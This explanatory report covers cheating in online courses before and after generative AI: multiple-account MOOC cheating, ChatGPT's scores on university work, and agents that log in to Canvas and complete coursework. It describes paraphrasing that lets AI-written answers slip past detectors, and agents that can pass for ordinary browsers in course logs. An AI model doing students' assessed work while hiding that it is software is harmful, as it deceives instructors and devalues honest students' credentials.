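# Generative AI, academic integrity and assessment in online courses

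## How did online courses check whose work it was before ChatGPT?

Academic integrity is the principle that students earn their grades with their own work and acknowledge what they take from others. An employer can learn something about a person from a pass in statistics only if that person, rather than a friend or hired writer, answered the questions. In a classroom, an instructor can watch an exam and learn how each student writes. In an online course, teacher and student may never meet, so the institution has to establish by other means who did the work.

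Checking whose work it was became harder in November 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict which words should come next. Given an essay title or a quiz question, it produces a fluent answer within seconds, with new wording each time. Online courses had already struggled for years with borrowed and bought work, and the checks they had in place in 2022 date from those years.

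### Courses, learners and graded work

A massive open online course, or MOOC, is open to anyone with an internet connection and usually awards a certificate to those who pass. Universities began offering MOOCs in large numbers around 2012, on platforms such as edX, Coursera and Udacity. Most people who start one never finish. *Detecting and Preventing "Multiple-Account" Cheating in Massive Open Online Courses* (Northcutt, Ho and Chuang, 2015) reports that 1.9 million enrolments led to about 155,000 certificates in 115 courses that Harvard and MIT ran on edX between 2012 and 2015.

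Asynchronous credit courses count towards a degree, and students work through them in their own time. They log in to the university's learning management system, a site such as Canvas, Blackboard or Moodle that holds the readings, assignments and grades. Live online classes meet by video at set times. Many courses combine the two.

In the United States, about 10.8 million students, 54.8% of the total, took at least one online course in autumn 2024, and 26.5% studied wholly online. Phil Hill, an analyst who publishes the newsletter On EdTech, calculated these shares in January 2026 from the enrolment returns that colleges file with the federal government. The share taking at least one online course rose from 26% in 2012 to about 37% in 2019, then jumped to 74% in 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic closed campuses. It has since fallen but remains well above its pre-pandemic trend. Graduate students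 are the most likely to study wholly online, at 40.5%. Hill's figures do not separate asynchronous courses from live ones, and they leave out people who take a MOOC without enrolling at a college. They also cover only a single reporting date each autumn, a weakness Hill noted in On EdTech in August 2026.

Much of the graded work is the same across these courses. Software marks multiple-choice and numerical quizzes as soon as learners submit them, which suits MOOCs particularly well; the Harvard and MIT courses averaged 141 graded questions each. In credit courses, instructors mark essays and forum posts. On a MOOC platform such as Coursera, where no teacher could read thousands of essays, learners mark one another's (peer grading). Timed exams open for a fixed period and then lock. Nobody watches learners do any of this work except the exams, and then only if the institution sends students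 to a test centre or pays for remote proctoring, meaning supervision by webcam, screen recording or a live invigilator.

### Copied and bought work

For written assignments, the main check was text-matching software. Programs such as Turnitin and SafeAssign compare each submission with web pages, publications and earlier student papers, then highlight the passages that match. This works against a student who pastes from an encyclopedia but does little against an essay that somebody wrote to order, because there is no earlier copy to find. *Contract cheating*, an article on the problem during the pandemic, concludes that no fully reliable tool existed for detecting every case of plagiarism or bought work.

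*The rise of contract cheating during the COVID-19 pandemic* credits the phrase "contract cheating" to the researchers Clarke and Lancaster. The phrase refers to students handing in work for credit that someone else did. Some scholars count only work bought from a company, often called an essay mill, while others include an essay that a sister or flatmate writes for free.

Estimates of contract cheating vary considerably with how it is defined. In one survey cited in *International Predictors of Contract Cheating in Higher Education*, Awdry found that 7.4% of students had used formal outsourcing, and 16.9% had outsourced work when unpaid help from friends and family was included. The same article reports Newton's analysis of 65 studies with 54,514 respondents, which found a historical average of 3.52% but 15.7% since 2014. Australian surveys, however, found a fall from 3.5% to 2.8% over the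 ten years to 2014, according to *Meaningful crime prevention or just an 'Act'*, an analysis of Australia's later law criminalising contract cheating services. *Why Students Do Not Engage in Contract Cheating* (Rundle, Curtis and Clare, 2019) puts the figure at about 3%. Among the 1,204 students it surveyed, the strongest reasons for not buying work were morality and the wish to learn.

Students could also buy answers to quizzes and problem sets from sites such as Chegg. *Why and how science students in the United States think their peers cheat more frequently online* cites an increase of almost 200% in students' use of such sites between 2019 and 2020.

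### The multiple-account method

MOOCs made it possible to cheat without a helper. Abazorius reported in *Study identifies new cheating method in MOOCs*, an article for MIT's news office, that Isaac Chuang of MIT and colleagues had noticed some edX users answering questions "faster than is humanly possible". Accounts were free, so a learner could open two. In the first, the "harvester", the learner guessed at a question and then clicked "show answer" to see the instructor's solution. The learner then typed that solution into the second, the "master", which earned the certificate. The researchers named the method CAMEO, for "copying answers using multiple existences online". Andrew Ho of Harvard estimated that a learner could earn a certificate this way in an hour.

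To find CAMEO users, Northcutt and colleagues compared pairs of accounts in the same course. For every question i that a pair had in common, they computed a gap:

Δtᵢ = (time the master submitted the correct answer) − (time the harvester saw the solution)

Two friends working side by side produce both positive and negative gaps, since each is sometimes ahead. Two strangers who joined the course weeks apart may produce only positive gaps, but long ones. Someone copying between accounts produces positive gaps of a few seconds or minutes.

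The researchers turned this into five filters, and a pair had to pass every one:

- The harvester almost always came first. If it led on x of n shared questions, the researchers described the underlying proportion by a Beta(0.5 + x, 0.5 + n − x) distribution and required a 90% probability that it exceeded 0.9. A pair with 12 out of 12 still fails this test.
- Nine in ten of the gaps were shorter than five minutes.
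- The master had earned a certificate and the harvester had not.
- The two accounts had shared an internet address at some point, directly or through a chain of linked accounts.
- Fewer than ten accounts used that address, which rules out most schools and internet cafés.

That left 1,237 certificates, earned by 657 people. They made up about 1% of all certificates in the 115 courses, though the share reached 5% in some courses. People with many certificates were far more likely to have cheated. Of the 73 people with 20 or more, 18 had used the method at least once. The rates varied widely by country and less so by subject.

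| Certificates earned by learners in, or in courses on | Share earned with the method |
|---|---|
| Albania | 12% |
| Indonesia | 4% |
| Serbia | 3% |
| Colombia | 2% |
| China | 2% |
| United States | 0.4% |
| Government, health and social science | 1.3% |
| Humanities, history, religion, design and education | 1.1% |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 0.7% |
| Computer science | 0.1% |

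The highest country rates come only from places with at least 20 identified users, so some rest on fairly small numbers. The total is best read as a minimum, because each filter excludes some real cheats to avoid accusing innocent pairs, and anyone who hid their internet address went undetected. The researchers also had no independent record of who had cheated. They concede that a parent might have answered correctly a few minutes after a child who clicked at random, although usernames such as "Curtis1" and "Curtis2" make that hard to believe for many pairs.

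Courses designed to make copying harder had a much lower rate of suspect certificates. Of the 37 science, technology, engineering and mathematics courses, 18 held back solutions until after the deadline, or gave each learner different numbers, for at least half of their questions. Those courses had 8 suspect certificates out of 11,717, against 171 out of 19,383 in the rest. This was not an experiment, and the courses may have differed in other ways, but these measures hinder copying so directly that it is easy to believe they reduced it. However, holding back solutions deprived learners of instant feedback, which is a large part of an online quiz's value, and varying the numbers works only for numerical questions, so it is of little use in subjects such as history.

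The best evidence on ordinary cheating in a MOOC comes from an experiment that Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues ran in 2014–15, described by Newton and Essex (2023) in *How Common is Cheating in Online Exams and did it Increase*. The researchers set a 2.5-hour online exam, told candidates not to consult outside material, and put up a website with all the exam questions and a button offering the answers. The website recorded which candidates clicked the button. Using those clicks and a check for copied text, the researchers estimated that around 30% had cheated. An honour code, a promise that learners tick before they start, did not appear to reduce cheating, but a sternly worded warning about the consequences did.

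### Did students cheat more online?

To measure cheating in credit courses, researchers mostly relied on asking students. *Optimized collusion prevention for online exams during social distancing* cites surveys from 2002 to 2015 in which 68% of undergraduates and 43% of graduate students admitted to cheating in assignments or exams. Early comparisons of online and face-to-face courses disagreed. Grijalva and colleagues found that about 3% of students admitted to cheating online, similar to the rate in traditional courses, while Lanier found more cheating online and Stuber-McEwen and colleagues found less.

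Watson and Sottile (2010), in *Cheating in the Digital Age*, surveyed 635 students at a university in Appalachia. Almost equal shares admitted to cheating in live classes (32.1%) and online ones (32.7%). Receiving answers from someone during a quiz or test was more common online (23.3% against 18.1%), while copying from a book or article without citing it was more common in live classes (13.2% against 5.0%). Yet 42.2% of students thought they would be more likely to cheat online, and only 10.2% thought they would be more likely to cheat in a live class. Later writers have sometimes repeated that four-to-one ratio as a measure of cheating, but it measures only students' opinions.

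A decade later, two of the same researchers found a clear difference. In *Academic Cheating in Online and Live College Courses During the COVID Pandemic*, Liang, Watson and colleagues surveyed students in 2020–21, and 42.3% admitted to cheating in online classes, compared with 28.3% in live ones. Three of those who admitted cheating online had been caught. The sample is weak, because about 10,000 students were invited but only 701 began the survey, and 178 of those left at the first question about cheating. Students who had cheated seem the most likely to have left, which would make both percentages too low, and there is no way to know whether both were affected equally.

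Newton and Essex pooled the research on cheating in online exams, which covered 25 samples and 4,672 university students, and found that 44.7% admitted cheating. The rate was 29.9% in samples from before the pandemic and 54.7% in those taken during it. The two groups are not fully comparable, because nearly all the earlier samples came from the United States and most were of business students. However, one study asked the same students about both periods, and its figures of 28.4% and 58.4% are close to the pooled ones. All these rates may be too low. In 23 of the 25 samples, the respondents were whoever chose to take part, and young men with weaker grades, who cheat more than average, answer voluntary surveys less. None of the studies used the available techniques for encouraging honest answers, which usually raise the reported rate.

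There is fairly good evidence that admitted cheating rose when universities moved their exams online in a few weeks, with little time to secure them. The evidence that long-established online courses had more cheating than classrooms is much weaker. Grades could still be meaningful even if some students cheated. Chan and Ahn (2023), in *Unproctored online exams provide meaningful assessment of student learning*, found that nearly 2,000 students' unsupervised online scores in spring 2020 correlated highly with their own earlier supervised scores.

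### The identity rule and the password

American colleges had a legal duty to check who their online students were. The duty dates from the Higher Education Opportunity Act of 2008 and works through accreditation, which a college needs before its students can receive federal financial aid. Under federal regulations, accrediting agencies must require colleges that offer distance courses to have a process for checking that the student who registers is the student who takes part. No equivalent rule covers classroom courses.

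The older wording of the requirement, reproduced in Minot State University's *Student Identification*, let colleges choose among a secure login and pass code, proctored examinations, or other effective technologies. Every college with a learning management system already issued passwords. Gallaudet University says it meets the requirement by giving each student a login and pass code, and Misericordia University's *Student Identity Verification Procedures and Distance Education* adds that students pay nothing for this. Accreditors accepted this method. The Higher Learning Commission, one of the large agencies, lists the login first among the permitted methods in its *Institutional Practices for Verification of Student Identity and Protection of Student Privacy*.

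A password shows only that someone who knows it has signed in. A student can give it to a paid substitute, or sign in and upload an essay from an essay mill, and the record looks the same as an honest student's. *A Method for Cheating Indication in Unproctored On-Line Exams* ranks login and password as the basic level of identification, below live video checks and biometrics such as fingerprints.

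From July 2020, the federal regulation on verifying students' identity no longer listed examples of acceptable checks. Officials removed the list because some colleges had done nothing more than issue a login, according to *Student Identity Verification* by WCET, a US association for digital learning in higher education. Under the current text, colleges must have processes that establish that the registered student is the one who "academically engages" in the course. They must also protect students' privacy and tell students at enrolment about any extra charge for identity checks, such as a proctoring fee.

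In May, the U.S. Department of Education (2026) circulated a draft revision that kept the identity requirement but removed the paragraph on privacy and charges. Neither the 2020 wording nor the draft requires colleges to use a particular method. The department finalised its wider overhaul of accreditation on 29 October 2026 (Spitalniak, 2026, *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul*). The new rule takes effect on 1 July 2027 (Henderson, 2026, *College Accreditation Rule Finalized*).

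## What can AI now do in an online course?

In early 2023, a learner could paste a quiz question into ChatGPT and often get a correct answer. By 2026, a learner could have an AI system operate the course site and complete the quizzes, essays and forum posts. Withholding solutions and varying the numbers in questions made it harder to cheat with multiple accounts, but these measures do little to stop cheating with an LLM, which works out a new answer to each question.

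### Single questions, 2023

In ChatGPT's first year, researchers tested it on questions from edX and Coursera MOOCs in several subjects and at several levels of difficulty. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, described their short paper and thought the accuracy good, but far below what a provider would need before using ChatGPT in a working course. A learner who only has to pass needs much less accuracy, since they can get a fair number of answers wrong, and more if the quiz allows second attempts.

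*Perception, performance, and detectability of conversational artificial intelligence across 32 university courses* (Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT with students in campus courses at New York University Abu Dhabi. For each course, a faculty member supplied ten questions from past homework, labs, quizzes or exams, with three randomly chosen student answers to each. In January 2023 the researchers had ChatGPT answer every question three times. They shuffled the six answers to each question and gave them to three graders per course, who had a marking guide and model solutions but did not know that ChatGPT had written half of the answers.

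In nine of the 32 courses, including Data Structures, Biopsychology, Cyberwarfare and Introduction to Public Policy, ChatGPT's average grade was either higher than the students' or not lower by a statistically significant amount. (The researchers give the number as 12 in their discussion, but they list only nine courses.) With only 30 answers on each side, the comparison could miss a modest real gap, so these results are better evidence that ChatGPT could pass than that it equalled the students.

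ChatGPT did worse than students in every mathematics and economics course. The gap was widest on mathematics questions, followed by trick questions. ChatGPT beat the students only on questions that called for factual knowledge. But it came close on questions that asked students to create something original, averaging 7.5 against their 7.9, so these questions may be less safe than teachers expect.

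The study excluded multiple-choice questions, which are the format MOOCs rely on most and the easiest work to delegate to ChatGPT. It also excluded anything that involved an image or an attached document, which was some of the hardest work for ChatGPT at the time.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran the answers through two AI detectors, which estimate whether an LLM wrote a text. They then put ChatGPT's answers through a common paraphrasing tool and tested the detectors again.

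| Detector | Student answers wrongly flagged as AI | ChatGPT answers missed | ChatGPT answers missed after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 18% | 32% | 95% |
| OpenAI's text classifier | 5% | 49% | 98% |

At that point, GPTZero flagged more than one in six honest answers and missed about a third of ChatGPT's. After paraphrasing, both detectors were close to useless. The paraphrasing test left out answers that contained code because the tool could not rewrite them, but the detectors had already missed about half of those.

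All of this concerns a model nearly four years old and is now useful mainly as a baseline. By January 2023, ChatGPT could produce work that would pass in a good share of ordinary university courses, and learners needed no special skill to get it.

### Almost any written assignment

*How I changed teaching after AI managed to do all my homework* (Kästner, 2026) describes an upper-level software course taught on campus, usually with 100 to 170 students. Around 2021, a colleague suggested trying GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on the reading quizzes. It gave convincing answers that met the marking guide without access to the paper that students had to read. Kästner changed nothing at the time, but five years later AI could do every assignment in the course.

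A committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reached much the same conclusion about a whole university. In an August 2026 report, the committee of students, staff, and faculty from every school wrote that AI can already give credible solutions and reasonable responses to "almost any written assignment in our undergraduate curriculum", including essays, mathematics and science problems, proofs and programming assignments (MIT, 2026). Mathematics had been ChatGPT's weakest subject in Abu Dhabi.

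The committee reached this judgement after five months of meetings, research and listening sessions. It was not reporting a marking experiment, and a "reasonable" response need not earn a top grade. But its members set and mark some of the most demanding undergraduate work anywhere. If they can find little written work that AI fails at, the designer of an introductory online course should assume that AI can do all the written work in that course.

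The committee also reported that fewer students came to office hours, fewer joined online discussions, and instructors found it much harder to judge progress. Students complained that rules on AI varied between instructors and were often unexplained. They said they were most tempted to use AI when they feared missing a deadline.

The committee's main advice on assessment was to reconsider what students should be able to do and then choose tasks that show whether they can do it. It suggested oral exams, portfolios built over a semester, and homework followed by a conversation about it in class. It was wary of giving exams more weight, because students would then have less reason to work through long problem sets and projects, and the exams would reward quick answers over sustained thought. It also opposed limiting the number of top grades, because that would make cheating more tempting.

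The committee advised against relying on AI detectors, which tend to miss partial use, such as an AI-written outline or an AI-edited section, and may flag non-native speakers' writing as AI-generated. It also rejected, for now, the "lockdown" browsers that block other programs during an exam, calling the current ones "buggy, error-prone" and likening them to surveillance. It was more hopeful about software that records successive versions of a document, since an essay that appears complete within minutes is at least a reason to ask questions.

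Much of this advice assumes that students are on campus. The committee wanted every subject to include regular face-to-face work, and it preferred exams with an invigilator in the room. An online course can use portfolios, version histories and conversations held by video, but the rest of the advice is harder to follow online.

### From chatbots to agents

An AI agent can open an assignment, write the essay and submit it, whereas a student who uses a chatbot still has to open the assignment, copy out the question, paste in the answer and press submit.

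A chatbot returns text and stops, but an agent works in a loop. The student gives it a goal, and the software sends that goal to an LLM along with the contents of the page on the screen. The LLM chooses one action, such as clicking a button, typing in a box or opening a link. The software carries out the action and sends the updated page to the LLM, which chooses the next action. This repeats until the LLM reports that the task is done. Because the agent receives the result of each step, it can correct mistakes and use sites that were not designed for agents. Anna Mills, in *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces*, found it "oddly satisfying" to watch agents describe their difficulties with the clumsy layout of Canvas.

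Mills, who teaches English at the College of Marin in California, tried Comet, a web browser from Perplexity with a built-in agent, on a free Canvas account that held no student data. It immediately began completing the quizzes. Other educators also posted videos in autumn 2025. The Verge's *Ai agents cheating school students* describes one in which OpenAI's ChatGPT agent writes an essay and submits it in Canvas, and another in which Perplexity's assistant completes a quiz. These trials established that agents can navigate a course site. They are much weaker evidence of how well agents score, although the MIT committee's judgement makes written answers seem unlikely to lower their scores.

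The California Virtual Campus is a network that supports online courses at the state's community colleges. Its November 2025 white paper, *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI*, relayed reports from faculty that AI agents were logging in to Canvas and completing quizzes, discussions and assignments for students.

The colleges could not easily confirm such reports from the logs of the learning management system (LMS), which show when an account signed in, which pages it opened and when it submitted something. An agent uses the student's own name and password, or works in a browser where the student has already signed in, so it leaves the same entries as the student would. Browsers also send each site a line of text naming the program, but the white paper warned that agents can pass for an ordinary browser such as Chrome. An unfamiliar internet address is weak evidence too,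 since students work from phones, libraries and offices.

Speed is a better clue, as it was with the multiple-account method in MOOCs. The California network suggested that colleges look at patterns of activity and time spent on assessments. But a student who drafts an essay elsewhere and pastes it in also appears to finish in a minute, so a fast submission justifies a closer look but does not prove who did the work.

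AI agents widen the gap that passwords had already left in the American identity rule. A student who wanted a substitute used to have to find one, pay them and trust them with a login, but an agent removes most of that trouble.

### Einstein

In late February 2026, Advait Paliwal, a 22-year-old entrepreneur, drew wide attention by launching Einstein, an agent for use with Canvas. According to an Inside Higher Ed article reproduced in UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026), the product's website promised that it would log in every day, watch lectures, do the reading, write papers, take part in discussions and submit homework, in any subject and while the student slept. These were advertising claims, but educators had already filmed general-purpose agents doing most of what the website described. Einstein was new in being sold openly as a replacement for the student.

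Paliwal dropped out of a master's programme in computer science at Brown University in 2024. In an interview for 404 Media's *What's the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework?*, he compared students to horses, which he said became freer once cars replaced carriages. He said he had tried to change the university from within as a teaching assistant, and had concluded that the only way to make such institutions evolve was to "bring reality to their face". He also questioned whether memorising things to perform a task counts as education.

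One of his critics, Matthew Kirschenbaum, who teaches English at the University of Virginia, agreed with part of the diagnosis. He told 404 Media that universities had come to treat education as a transaction, in which students pay tuition for a credential. If a course is only a transaction, software can carry it out. Kirschenbaum thought people would forget Einstein within a year, but he saw it as a sign of what was coming for colleges and schools.

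Instructure, the company that owns Canvas, sent Paliwal a cease-and-desist letter, and he took the website down. The letter dealt with a small company that marketed its product solely for doing coursework on Canvas. It did not affect general-purpose agents, which come from much larger companies and can do homework among many other tasks.

### Should agents have to identify themselves?

In October 2025, months before Einstein appeared, the Modern Language Association (MLA), the main American society for scholars of language and literature, warned that agents could complete assignments "without any student involvement". It called for a broader response, with educators, lawmakers and LMS companies working together so that colleges could block agents.

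The California network asked Instructure's executives for tools within Canvas to detect and block agents, openness about the company's technical plans, and agreements with AI companies to block certain ways of accessing Canvas. By November 2025 Instructure had issued a brief statement on AI and academic honesty, and the network described the company's leaders as "currently grappling" with the problem. Canvas did not reply when 404 Media asked about Einstein.

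Meanwhile, the state office that oversees the community colleges was testing lockdown browsers and network-level blocks with cybersecurity partners. The network advised colleges to act locally as well. Its list included:

- a review of login rules, including any second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone;
- fewer access tokens, the keys that let outside programs connect to Canvas directly;
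- training in responsible AI use for faculty and students;
- honesty policies that explicitly mention AI agents and digital impersonation.

Stricter logins and fewer tokens will probably do little to stop an agent that works in a browser. The student can enter the login code and then let the agent take over, and an agent that uses the same pages as a student needs no token. The network conceded that no single technical solution would work in every situation. It was also reluctant to resort to in-person proctoring, which would be hardest on working adults, students with disabilities and others who depend on fully online courses.

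If a college cannot recognise an agent from its behaviour, the agent could instead be made to identify itself. Mills, who serves on the MLA's AI task force, argued in the 404 Media interview that society could decide that "bots need to be labeled as bots" in some places online and build the infrastructure for it. The technology need not be complicated. The agent would send a recognisable signal with its requests, and the LMS could then block it, flag the submission or allow it in courses that permit agents. Mills expected the work to be ongoing, as it is in cybersecurity.

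On 10 August 2026 the New York Times reported on American students who had AI agents do entire online courses. According to a summary of the report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *智能体成“逃课神器”？* (2026), the tools students use most, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the writing assistant Grammarly, did not refuse to write a whole paper. The summary also says that their makers did not stop their models from logging in to Canvas or Blackboard, and had not acted on educators' request that agents identify themselves on those sites. The paper-writing tests measured whether the tools would comply, not what grade the papers would have earned.

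*Six Words and a Login*, an essay rawveg wrote with AI assistance, quotes Perplexity as telling the newspaper that a labelling requirement "would put the student's privacy and security at risk". This argument is weak as it stands, because the college already knows the student's name, grades and every page the account has opened, and a label would add only that software was operating the account. The argument is stronger for students who use an agent because a disability makes the site hard to operate. They would have to reveal that to every instructor, unless the college could approve such use in advance. This hardly justifies having no label, but it is a reason to design one carefully.

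Perplexity had earlier given a different answer when The Verge asked about cheating with its agents. A spokesperson said that "every learning tool since the abacus has been used for cheating" and that cheaters ultimately cheat only themselves. Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, had reposted a video of the company's agent doing someone's online homework and commented, "Absolutely don't do this." The Verge pointed out that the company's own advertisements showed the same use.

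Mills told 404 Media that cheating in online courses also harms honest students. People who work full time or raise families rely on these courses to get an education at all, she said, and if employers stop believing in the courses, honest students lose what they worked for. Her argument seems stronger than the view that cheating harms only the cheat. An employer can learn something about an applicant from a certificate only if few people get one without learning anything, because the certificate doesn't show which applicants those are.

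Labelling, though, depends on the cooperation of the companies that build agents, and neither side has an easy answer to this weakness. If the largest ones took part, an LMS could detect the products that most students already have, and casual use would probably fall. But the developer of a product like Einstein would have a strong reason to leave the label out.

The companies also have customers among both students and educators. Six days before the Times report, OpenAI's *New ways to learn and teach with ChatGPT Work and Codex* (2026) announced plugins for schoolteachers, college educators and college students, and described AI as moving from answering questions to carrying out "complex, multi-step work". California State University signed a multimillion-dollar agreement with OpenAI in 2025. IT之家 quotes a member of that university system who had received no guidance on discouraging students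 from using AI, but plenty of opportunities to learn to use it.

### Which tasks are most exposed?

Automatically graded quizzes are the easiest work for students to hand over to an AI agent, because the page contains everything the agent needs, the answers are short, and no person reads them. Watching lecture videos is just as easy to hand over where the course counts views, because an agent can open a video and let it play.

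An AI agent can read classmates' discussion posts and reply in a student's name, so posts no longer reliably show that the student is present. Karen Costa, who has taught online for 20 years, recalled in the Times report that she had wondered whether she was interacting only with robots. MIT's instructors could at least see that discussion had thinned out. Where posts earn marks and agents write them, the forum may stay busy, and the instructor then can't tell from the number of posts who is taking part.

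Essays, problem sets and programs fit the MIT committee's description. Written reflections, in which learners describe how they approached a task or what they took from it, are probably no safer, even though they are personal. An LLM can invent a plausible difficulty and lesson, and an instructor who has never met the learner has nothing to compare them with. Even in the 2023 Abu Dhabi study, ChatGPT came closer to matching the students on questions at the top of the knowledge scale, where the researchers placed awareness of one's own thinking, than on those in the middle.

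A reflection is harder to fake when it refers to something the instructor already knows, such as a comment on an earlier draft or a point from a live session. The California network recommended such tasks, which it described as process-based, interactive and personalised, along with longer projects. It claimed only that they were "more resistant to automation", and had no trial to support this. Practical work also gives some protection, since an agent in a browser cannot build a circuit or interview a neighbour, though it can write up an interview that never took place.

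Videos that learners record of themselves are still harder to fake with AI than text. When Kästner stopped using homework to test understanding, he kept a video demonstration alongside exams and conversations with a teaching assistant. A recording at least requires the learner to appear and speak, unless they take the trouble to generate a likeness. But they may be reading a script written by an LLM, and a recording gives the instructor no chance to ask follow-up questions.

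Kästner and the MIT committee both turned to live conversation, where a learner has to explain on the spot why, for example, the second step of a solution follows from the first. An agent that fills in web pages can't help with that. Conversations take far more staff time than quizzes, and Kästner admits that some of the changes he made go against what research on teaching recommends.

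## How many learners submit AI-written work?

Published figures range from about 2% of learners to 90% of answers, mostly because researchers counted different things, used different methods and got replies from different groups of learners. Broadly, most learners now use AI somewhere in their courses, and around one in ten admit to submitting work that it produced. Studies that examined learners' writing instead of asking about it suggest a higher number, but how much higher is unclear.

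### Using AI and cheating with it

A student who asks ChatGPT to explain a theorem has used AI, but has not submitted AI-written work unless they hand in text it wrote, such as a paragraph pasted into an essay. Whether either use is cheating depends on the course, since one instructor may require a use of AI that another forbids.

British figures suggest that estimates depend heavily on how AI use is defined. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) polled 1,054 full-time undergraduates in December 2025 for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank. It listed ways of using generative AI "to prepare assessed work" and asked students which they had ever done. Almost all (94%) had done at least one. The most common were having AI explain concepts (61%) and summarise an article (49%). Only 12% had put AI-generated text directly into assessed work,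 up from 3% in the 2024 survey and 8% in the 2025 survey.

The 12% leaves out students who changed the text first. A quarter of students had edited AI-generated text before including it, and 17% of students had edited it with a digital tool. Students could tick several answers, so the three groups overlap by an unknown amount, and somewhere between 25% and 54% had used text that began with an AI. Because the question included the word "ever", a student who did this once in three years counts the same as one who does it every week.

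In the same poll, 15% of students said they would "typically consider" it acceptable to include AI text directly, slightly more than the 12% who had done so. Some of the 12% therefore probably did not think they were cheating, and they may have been right if their courses set AI-assisted tasks. These figures are for full-time undergraduates in general, not for online students.

### Traces in the writing

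The best before-and-after evidence from an online course comes from a free MOOC on the ethics of AI, which the University of Helsinki and its partners have run since late 2020. The course takes about 54 hours, and learners write short essays that other learners review. *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers* (Leppänen, Aunimo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 56,878 essays in English by 3,582 learners. The essay questions stayed the same throughout. The researchers compared 21,869 essays from before ChatGPT's release with 22,227 from December 2023 to October 2024. They left out the year in between because they expected ChatGPT use to grow slowly during it.

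| Average per essay | Before ChatGPT | December 2023 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens (words and punctuation marks) | 150.5 | 230.1 |
| Number of sentences | 6.9 | 9.8 |
| Tokens per sentence | 24.9 | 25.6 |
| Type-token ratio | 0.617 | 0.577 |
| "Foster", uses per 100,000 tokens | 5.6 | 60.3 |
| "Crucial", uses per 100,000 tokens | 11.8 | 90.1 |
| "Delve", uses per 100,000 tokens | 0.3 | 2.9 |

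Essays grew by about half, almost entirely because learners wrote more sentences. Length jumped around March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out.

The type-token ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number, so "the cat and the dog" scores 4/5, or 0.8. A lower ratio means a less varied vocabulary, and earlier research had found lower ratios in AI text. But the ratio also falls as a text gets longer, because every writer repeats words such as "the" and "of". Part of the fall would therefore have happened even if learners had written every word themselves.

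"Foster" and "delve", which LLMs are known to overuse, both became more than ten times as common. "Foster" went from roughly one use in 120 essays to one in seven, while "delve" rose to only about one use in 150 essays. The rise in "delve" is good evidence that some learners used an LLM, but the word is too rare to show how many.

The essay lengths don't settle the share either. Suppose that learners who wrote for themselves still averaged 150 tokens, and that essays by an LLM averaged L tokens. The share p of LLM essays that would produce the new average is:

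p = (230 − 150) / (L − 150)

If the LLM essays averaged 300 tokens, 53% of essays would have come from an LLM. The estimate falls to 32% at 400 tokens and 20% at 550. Nobody knows the actual average for these learners, so Leppänen and colleagues conclude only that "a meaningful proportion" probably submitted work that an LLM had at least partly written, and they could not identify which essays these were.

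The researchers also considered innocent explanations. Many of the learners probably do not speak English as a first language, and some may have written in their own language and had an LLM translate. The researchers thought this was less likely to be the main cause, because translation might explain the new vocabulary but not the extra length. But people who struggle in English may well write more in their own language, so translation could explain the length too. Learners may also have picked up words like "delve" from reading AI text. And the researchers had no information on age, country or background, so they could not check whether the mix of learners had changed by 2024.

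A much higher figure comes from an introductory MOOC on the Internet of Things, the network of everyday devices that collect and exchange data. *AI See What You Did There* (Nurmi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,045 learner responses with AI-generated text. A large majority were strongly similar to the AI text in both wording and meaning, whichever LLM and similarity measure the study used. The highest share was 90.1%.

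Measures of wording typically count the words or phrases that two texts share. Measures of meaning usually convert each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts about the same thing get similar lists. They then calculate how close the two lists are, often on a scale where 1 means identical. With either kind of measure, the researcher must choose a threshold above which a match counts as strong, and a lower threshold produces a higher percentage of strong matches.

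Correct answers to a factual question resemble one another whoever wrote them. If asked what a temperature sensor does in a smart heating system, a careful learner and an LLM will give answers with the same meaning and many of the same words. Running the same comparison on answers from before ChatGPT would provide a baseline. A figure of 90% would mean little if 80% of those earlier answers also counted as AI-like, but it would be alarming if 10% did. Nurmi and colleagues give neither a threshold nor a result for earlier answers in their abstract. Without a baseline, the 90.1% is better evidence that the course's questions do little to separate learners from LLMs than that LLMs wrote nine in ten answers.

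A small study of undergraduates relied on more direct traces. *Measuring Students’ Use of AI in Short Answer Questions*, presented in April 2026, describes an online Canvas course on intellectual virtues, the habits of mind that make a good thinker. The students came from three philosophy courses, and the researchers did not explicitly tell them until afterwards that AI use was the subject. Across 507 short answers from 79 students, the researchers searched for two things:

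- signs in an answer that the student had pasted the question into a chatbot, which they found in 18 answers after checking four of the questions;
- leftover formatting code of the kind that comes along when someone copies from a chatbot's page, which they found in 9 answers.

These 27 answers came from 18 of the 77 students, or 23%. Two people also independently read a random 15% of the answers and discussed their disagreements. Altogether, the researchers concluded that a chatbot had answered at least one question for 28 students, or 36%. They regard this as an underestimate, because they read so few answers by hand. But human readers sometimes mistake a stiff or generic answer for a chatbot's, which could make the figure too high, so 23% is a safer minimum.

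Companies that sell AI detectors have far more text to examine. According to Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (2026), Turnitin's tools found "at least some" evidence of AI writing in half of the student work they assessed. This is the share of pieces of work, not of students, and it includes essays with only one AI-written passage. It also depends on the detector's accuracy.

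### What learners admit

Researchers can distinguish between kinds of help by asking learners directly. Lepp (2027) did this in *Understanding Generative AI Use in Programming MOOCs*, which covered two introductory courses taught in Estonian during the 2025/26 academic year. One course took four weeks and about 26 hours, and the other took eight weeks and about 78 hours. Learners did all the assignments and weekly tests at home without supervision, and the courses were graded pass or fail. Course staff advised learners to work independently.

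At the end, participants reported whether they had used generative AI tools at least once during the course. In the shorter course 142 of 187 (75.9%) had, and in the longer one 150 of 182 (82.4%) had. The difference could be due to chance. Those who had used AI then ticked what they had used it for.

| Purpose, as a share of those who used AI | Shorter course | Longer course |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging (finding and fixing errors in code) | 76.1% | 88.7% |
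| Having code explained | 48.6% | 43.3% |
| Generating ideas | 26.8% | 42.0% |
| Generating code solutions | 11.3% | 12.0% |
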